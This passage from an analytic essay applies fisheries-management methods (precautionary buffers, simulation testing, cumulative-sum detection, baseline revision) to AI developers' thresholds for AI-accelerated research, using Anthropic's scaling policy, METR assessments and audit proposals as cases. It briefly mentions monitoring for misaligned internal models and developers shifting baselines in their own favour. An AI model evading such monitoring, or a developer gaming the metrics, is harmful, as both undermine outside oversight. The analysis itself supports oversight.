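The paper notes that New Zealand and Australia already use similar limits, although in New Zealand half of BMSY triggers a rebuilding plan, whereas under this rule it ends fishing. The result also depends heavily on the factor of three, which comes from a statistical rule of thumb rather than evidence about fish. By the same reasoning, a factor of two would cut the fishing rate by 1% for each 1% the stock fell below its target, so fishing would stop only when no fish were left. A factor of five would stop it at 75% of the target. The paper therefore gives stronger support for acting earlier and more steeply under uncertainty than for stopping at half of BMSY.

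For AI, a developer taking a robust approach would list the baselines that the data can't rule out and apply its trigger to the highest resulting ratio. This protects against choosing a convenient baseline, but someone still has to decide which baselines are plausible enough to include, because a single absurdly low one would keep the trigger permanently tripped.

### Testing the whole rule by simulation

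A buffer that seems right in theory can still fail when managers use it year after year, because each decision changes the stock they measure next. Management strategy evaluation tests the whole process. Scientists simulate a population whose true size they know and generate surveys of it with realistic errors. They feed only those surveys into the estimation method, apply the rule to the estimate, remove the resulting catch and repeat the process for the next year. After many runs, they can see how often the true population fell too low and how much people caught.

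Aldrin and colleagues tested five versions of the whaling algorithm in this way. Their simulated whales had ages and sexes, and bred more slowly as the population grew. In most scenarios the algorithm received a survey estimate every five years, with random error, and it was never given the true number. The team ran each of 33 scenarios 100 or 400 times, simulating 300 years of whaling in each run. In some scenarios the stock started at 30% of its original size. In others the surveys were wrong by 50%, whalers had reported only half of their past catches, or sudden events halved the population about once every 50 years.

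Earlier tests had stopped after 100 years. In one low-productivity scenario, scientists had adjusted three versions of the algorithm so that the whale stock would be at 60%, 66% or 72% of its original size by then. After 300 years, the same versions left it at 73%, 74% and 76%. Whales breed so slowly that the stock was still recovering after 100 years, so the shorter test made the versions look more different than they were in the long run.

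The most generous version aimed to hold the stock at 66% after 300 years. Aldrin and colleagues judged that it might allow too much whaling in six of the 33 scenarios, where it had an appreciable chance of driving the population too low. In three of the six, the surveys overestimated the number of whales by 50%. A buffer based on random error gives little protection against this kind of bias. The 4% cut that the Pacific council chose for its data-rich stocks would barely help if fisheries scientists overestimated a stock by 50%.

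An AI version of this test would need a simulated history of AI progress in place of the whales. Its designers would have to assume how much better models speed up work on their successors, how closely benchmark scores follow real capability, how long developers take to respond, and what effect a response has. The effect of a response is especially hard to predict. Fish left in the water after managers cut a catch can breed, but if one developer pauses, its competitors may continue and could even speed up.

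Even a very simple version is informative, though. Suppose a developer measures its pace as an average over the last 12 months, and the true pace rises each year by half the old pace. The average then lags the current pace by 0.25, so when it reaches 1.75, the current pace is already 2. This delay uses up the whole buffer, leaving no room for measurement error. If the developer also needs three months to respond, it would have to act at an average of 1.625 even with perfect measurements. That falls to about 1.42 if it allows for an error of 0.16 and treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

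If the limit refers to a full year's progress, as Anthropic's wording literally does, the three months still count as a delay but the averaging doesn't, and the trigger would be about 1.64. The earlier figure of 1.75 is therefore a trigger for a developer that can respond at once or whose pace is barely changing.

### The cost of a buffer and disputes over σ

The usual complaint about buffers is that they penalize people for somebody else's ignorance. A crew fishing a poorly studied stock may lose 31% of its catch even though nobody has shown that the stock is in trouble. The factors of two and four behind such cuts are also judgments and, according to the Gulf Council's inventory, do not come from a formal analysis of how assessments had turned out.

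An AI developer could make the same complaint. The table below gives the chance that the developer would act at a single assessment, with and without a buffer. The buffers are set on the assumption that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

| True ratio | σ = 0.16, trigger 2 | σ = 0.16, trigger 1.75 | σ = 0.30, trigger 2 | σ = 0.30, trigger 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 7% |
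| 1.5 | 4% | 17% | 17% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 99% | 77% | 94% |

With the smaller error, the buffer greatly improves the chance of acting at a true ratio of 2 and causes moderately more false alarms at 1.5. With the larger error, a developer whose true ratio is 1.5 would act almost half the time.

Buffers also create a new dispute, over the size of σ. Raising σ from 0.16 to 0.30 lowers the trigger from 1.75 to 1.55, which gives a developer that wants to keep going a reason to argue for a small σ and its critics a reason to argue for a large one. The developer also holds most of the data that would settle the question.

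The best reply is that uncertainty causes disputes with or without a buffer. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes an international commission that struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total catch because its members doubted the stock assessments. In 2002 the commission began to develop a rule, agreed in advance, for adjusting the catch as new data arrived. Such a rule at least lets people argue about σ before they know whom the answer will hurt. It can't make them agree on everything, and the paper's subtitle calls the work "a somewhat frustrating struggle". And the whaling commission had not put its procedure into practice when Hammond and Donovan described it.

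An agreed minimum for σ would prevent the worst abuse, which is reporting a small error by assuming that most of the model is known. According to the Gulf Council's inventory, the Caribbean council's draft rule includes such a minimum. It requires a σ of at least 1.5 times the minimum for stocks with moderate data, and generally at least twice the minimum for those with limited or outdated assessments. A developer could adopt a similar minimum, based on how much independent teams disagree when they analyse the same scores. It could then earn a later trigger by publishing better data, whereas without a buffer it gains nothing from reducing the uncertainty.

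This answers the complaint about disputes better than the complaint about cost. A buffer causes some needless action, and the cost rule justifies one only if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Much therefore depends on who chooses the cost ratio. Under P*, the council chooses it, not the scientists or the fishing companies alone. An AI developer that sets its own trigger would pay for most false alarms, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. The developer is therefore likely to choose too small a buffer, even if its estimate of σ is honest.

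## When a crossing or a doubtful baseline should prompt review

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the declaration appeared in an amendment to the company's share prospectus and that he found no separate announcement. Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", since its policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold but called that assessment uncertain.

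The prospectus adds that Anthropic is still assessing the data and evaluating what the crossing implies. People often confuse these two tasks with each other and with a third, deciding whether a doubling was the right threshold.

| What is reviewed | What should start the review | What the review can change |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its safeguards | The measured ratio reaches the trigger, a much stronger model arrives, or a serious incident occurs | Testing, security, release or further training |
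| The baseline estimate | A date set in advance, new evidence about the baseline years, or a change of index or method | The baseline, and with it the measured ratio |
| The threshold ratio | New evidence about how much acceleration is dangerous | The multiple itself |

A developer should not postpone reviewing a system because the baseline is doubtful. Suppose the current pace is 22 points a year and analysts think baselines of 10 and 12 are equally likely. The ratio is then either 2.2 or 1.83, so there is a 50% chance that the pace has at least doubled. Under the cost rule, the developer should act if a miss is any worse than a false alarm. A developer allowed to wait until the baseline was settled could delay action simply by questioning it.

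Anthropic reviews the system in a Risk Report, which estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If the case for continuing depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. For the doubling threshold, Anthropic plans internal monitoring that includes using AI to search the company's development logs for threats. Williams and Freund note that the company describes such goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

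The threshold ratio should change only for reasons unrelated to the latest measurement. If safety work used to take ten of the 20 weeks in each model generation, a ratio of two marked the point at which it no longer fit. If the work now takes five weeks, a developer has a case for a ratio of four. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a sensible trigger because it doesn't depend on how close the company is to a threshold.

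### A new baseline with the same ratio

Anthropic's ratio has stayed at two since February 2026, but its baseline hasn't stayed the same. The February policy referred to progress in 2018–2024. The version in force since 8 July names no years. Anthropic now requires the pace to be double two baselines at once:

- the pace it would expect without significant help from AI;
- the fastest pace it has observed without such help, over at least three model generations.

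It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

According to its notes, Anthropic made the July revision because progress might hold steady or even slow while still being much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count as a crossing, because progress might then continue at the same pace.

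Both comparisons must reach 2, so the lower ratio determines the result. On METR's central figures, the ratio is about 1.6 against the pace without AI and 1.9 against the earlier pace, if the years before October 2025 contain no faster stretch. The ratio of 3.2 against 2018–2024 no longer matters under the policy. The two lower ratios weaken Ajeya Cotra's claim, quoted by thezvi, that the company had already crossed the threshold, at least if the claim refers only to observed progress. It is easier to defend for expected progress, the basis on which Anthropic reached the same conclusion days later.

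Choosing the fastest past pace also tends to set the baseline too high. Suppose a company had four earlier stretches, all with a true pace of 10 points a year, and measured each with a standard error of 2. The highest of the four measurements would average about 12, so the threshold would average about 24 instead of 20. Requiring three model generations reduces the problem, because pace measured over a longer stretch has a smaller error.

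Someone also has to decide which periods were free of significant help from AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August report that the 2025 speed-up had other causes. If that is right, those faster months can count towards the baseline, provided the period is long enough. If it is wrong, counting them would include AI's early contribution in the baseline and raise the threshold for detecting its later contribution.

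### Fixed dates and events

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models up to 30 days before publication. The facts in a report can therefore be seven months old by the time the next one comes out. If progress is twice as fast as before, those seven months bring as much progress as 14 months used to.

The policy therefore adds reviews triggered by events. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also do so within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). These reviews can happen sooner than scheduled ones, but they leave more room for judgment because the company decides whether a model is "significantly" different.

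*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine things that change slowly, such as governance, at set intervals, review major changes when they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if one of them failed. For example, a finding that a developer's pace had not doubled could lapse when the developer changed its index or trained a much stronger model.

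Another reason a baseline review needs fixed dates is that analysts who re-examine the baseline only after an apparent crossing will find only the errors that cause false alarms. In the first section's example, they would correct the baseline estimate of 8, which caused a false alarm, but not the estimate of 12, which caused a miss and so would not prompt a review. Over many such reviews, the corrections would mostly raise the baseline.

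A review could also start when the 95% interval for the ratio comes to include the threshold of 2. With METR's error of about 0.16 on a log scale, this happens at a measured ratio of 1.46. With an error of 0.30, it happens at 1.11, when the pace has barely changed. An interval that wide reflects uncertainty in the data more than a change at the company, so it is a good reason to improve the baseline estimate but not to halt training. Waiting until the whole interval is above 2 would be much too slow, because the measured ratio would have to reach 2.74 even with the smaller error.

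### Waiting for a crossing to persist

Developers often require an acceleration to last before it counts. OpenAI, for example, requires "several months". This keeps a single outlier model from triggering the rule, but it also delays the response when there is the least time to respond. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month wait allows as much progress as a year did before.

A persistence rule also has to specify which measurement must stay above the threshold. Suppose a developer measures its pace every month, with a standard error as large as the old pace itself. At twice the old pace, averaging the readings over a year gives a relative error of about 0.14, close to the error METR reported. But if the true pace is exactly double, each monthly reading has a 50% chance of falling below double, and the chance that six in a row exceed it is only 1 in 64. Even if the true pace is three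 times the old one, the chance of six readings in a row above double is about 35%.

Twelve-month averages are steadier, but a second one taken a month later adds little evidence because the two share 11 months of data. If one average has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, requiring the next one to cross the threshold too lowers that chance only to about 7%. With two independent measurements, it would be 1%. Waiting for more readings also doesn't correct a wrong baseline, because every reading is divided by it.

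### A cumulative-sum test

Statisticians have a better way to combine noisy readings. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed a reference value. If the old pace is 1 and the developer wants to detect a pace of 2, the usual reference value is halfway between them:

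new total = previous total + current reading − 1.5,

or zero if the result is negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pace | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

With an alarm level of 3, the test fires in month 5. A rule requiring three consecutive readings above 2 would not have fired. The weak reading in month 4 lowers the total slightly, but the total still includes the evidence from earlier months.

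The alarm level sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. These averages come from a standard approximation and assume independent monthly readings with the same error as before.

| Alarm level | Months between alarms if the pace has not changed | Months to detect a doubling | Earlier progress that occurs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 9 months |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 13 months |
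| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 17 months |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 21 months |

Raising the level from 2 to 3 delays detection by two months but makes false alarms about three times rarer. Raising it further is less worthwhile, because few companies need a test that gives a false alarm only once in 78 years.

The test still depends on the baseline. If analysts underestimate it by 20%, an unchanged pace looks like 1.25 times the baseline, and its errors grow in proportion. With an alarm level of 3, false alarms then come about every 22 months instead of every ten years. A true pace of 1.5 would also set off the test, after about 17 months on average. An alarm therefore shows that either the pace or the way people measure it has probably changed. That is a reasonable basis for reviewing the system and the baseline, but a halt also needs a direct estimate of the ratio. AI developers don't produce a comparable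 model every month, so their readings would be fewer and less independent than the table assumes.

### When NOAA would change a reference point

Fisheries scientists have more experience revising baselines. US rules require managers to re-estimate a stock's maximum sustainable yield when long-term environmental conditions, fishing technology or scientific information change. A run of years with few young fish is a difficult case. Methot and colleagues, writing for the US fisheries agency NOAA, give three possible explanations. Fishing may have removed too many spawners, which managers can reverse. The environment may have been bad for a short time, which a robust catch rule might handle. Or the environment may have changed long enough to justify a new reference point.

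Managers can make two kinds of error here. A Type I error is to conclude that the environment has changed when it hasn't. A Type II error is to overlook a change that has happened. Methot and colleagues generally worry more about Type I. If managers wrongly blame the environment, they lower the target, the depleted stock looks healthier, and boats may continue to fish it hard. The guidance therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an environmental cause. It recommends four tests, taken from international workshops:

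- Evidence of environmental change is consistent.
- Several stocks show the change.
- The stock has responded little to changes in fishing, or scientists can account for any link between fishing and the environment.
- There is strong reason to think that conditions will not return to normal before the next major assessment.

The guidance requires less for some updates. Scientists can routinely revise growth rates and the sizes of fish that boats catch, using an average over five years or one generation of fish, whichever is longer. Methot and colleagues suggest making these updates part of the ordinary assessment, without amending the management plan each time. For the number of young fish, which varies too much to average over so short a period, they prefer a long-term average unless there is strong evidence of a lasting shift.

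They also describe a compromise that nobody seems to have tried. Managers would use current conditions to judge whether a stock needs rebuilding, but would start reducing the fishing rate at a point based on the long-term record. Boats would then have to fish a shrinking stock less, whatever had caused the decline. This resembles the Australian rule that combines dynamic B0 with a fixed limit.

For AI, the dangerous error is in the other direction, because raising the baseline makes a crossing disappear. The equivalent presumption would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to raise it. Evidence from several companies would help meet that burden, much as evidence from several stocks does, since a fault in a benchmark should affect everyone's models. But if downward revisions are accepted much more easily than upward ones, the baseline will drift too low and cause more false alarms.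 A developer should accept that only if it considers missed crossings worse than false alarms.

### Exceptional circumstances

A catch rule that scientists have tested by simulation is reliable only under conditions like those in the simulations. Many such rules therefore include an exceptional-circumstances clause, which lets managers set the formula aside when new data fall outside the tested range. An unexpectedly poor survey or the loss of a survey that the formula needs could qualify. The commission for southern bluefin tuna, for example, has its scientists check for such circumstances every year. Scientists typically ask first whether an observation is outside the range, then whether it matters for the stock, and then whether to keep the formula's catch, change it or test a new rule.

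The range has to be wide enough that managers rarely suspend the rule because of chance variation. If scientists monitor five independent indicators and each has a 5% chance per year of falling outside its range by luck, at least one will do so in about 23% of years, and suspending the rule that often would leave it with little force.

An AI developer could use the same kind of clause if its index reached its maximum, if it stopped running a benchmark, or if it trained a model unlike any in the baseline. The clause should specify what happens while the rule is suspended. If nothing takes the rule's place, a developer near its threshold has a reason to call the circumstances exceptional. Keeping the previous restrictions in force, or treating the trigger as reached, would remove most of that incentive.

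### Who gains from a revision

The case for revision is that known errors shouldn't remain in a safety rule. Anthropic's July change addressed a real ambiguity, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A policy that nobody could correct would lose credibility the first time it was plainly wrong.

The objection is that the developer knows which answer each revision will produce. The July version took effect one week before the date that the August risk report covered. Zinner reports that METR later used the private report's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for that date. Requiring two comparisons where one might have sufficed made the threshold harder to cross. That doesn't show that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing it, and the stated reason is a good one. But outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to a change made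 so close to the measurement.

A similar argument in 2025 was about a commitment rather than a baseline. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define its fourth level of safety measures, including warning-sign tests, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it could change its commitments only through a defined process. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic decided to drop this commitment in March 2025, two months before the release. Obsolete accepted that safety plans need updating, but wanted companies to distinguish clearly between clarifying a commitment and abandoning it.

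One remedy is for a developer to fix its data and method in advance by publishing the baseline years, models, index version and code before it knows the result. But specific methods can become outdated as research advances, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing several detailed testing requirements in October 2024. A developer therefore also needs an agreed way to replace a fixed method, for example by scoring the same models on the old index and the new one.

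Publishing results under both baselines takes less work. If the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.83, readers can see that the revised baseline removed the crossing. METR (2026) did something comparable when it updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report, publishing both versions and an appendix on the differences. NOAA's guidance recommends labelling some new reference points as transitional until they have settled over several assessments. A developer could continue to act on the higher ratio for one review cycle, but should correct an obvious arithmetic mistake immediately.

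Neither remedy helps if the developer alone decides which revisions are legitimate, so there is a case for giving that decision to an outside body. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from seeking out friendly auditors, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They admit that auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by a company, because the methods for doing so don't exist.

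Having an outside body decide whether a threshold has been crossed wouldn't always produce a stricter answer. METR had unusually deep access, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence from what it published. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. An independent body might well have agreed. Its main advantage might have been telling the public in August, rather than November, how close the call was.

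### What policies and laws require

Anthropic's policy allows outsiders to give input but not to make the decision. It requires an outside review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Whether Anthropic must have its judgment checked therefore depends partly on that same judgment. Anthropic declared in November that it has met the threshold because of its expectations for future models, but it says its newest released model has not, so it is unclear whether any existing model triggers the requirement. The Trust can request a review in any case.

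Changes to the policy itself need a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and approval from the board in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

The law also requires some reviews. METR's *Notes* include a guide to four sets of rules for frontier developers: California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU code agree to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they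 have reason to believe they are no longer adequate.

SB 53 leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer and doesn't mention baselines. If a company replaced its 2018–2024 baseline with its own fastest past pace, it would probably have to publish and justify the change, since this alters what counts as a crossing. It might not have to if it kept the same wording and re-estimated the pace of those years, even if its measured ratio changed just as much.
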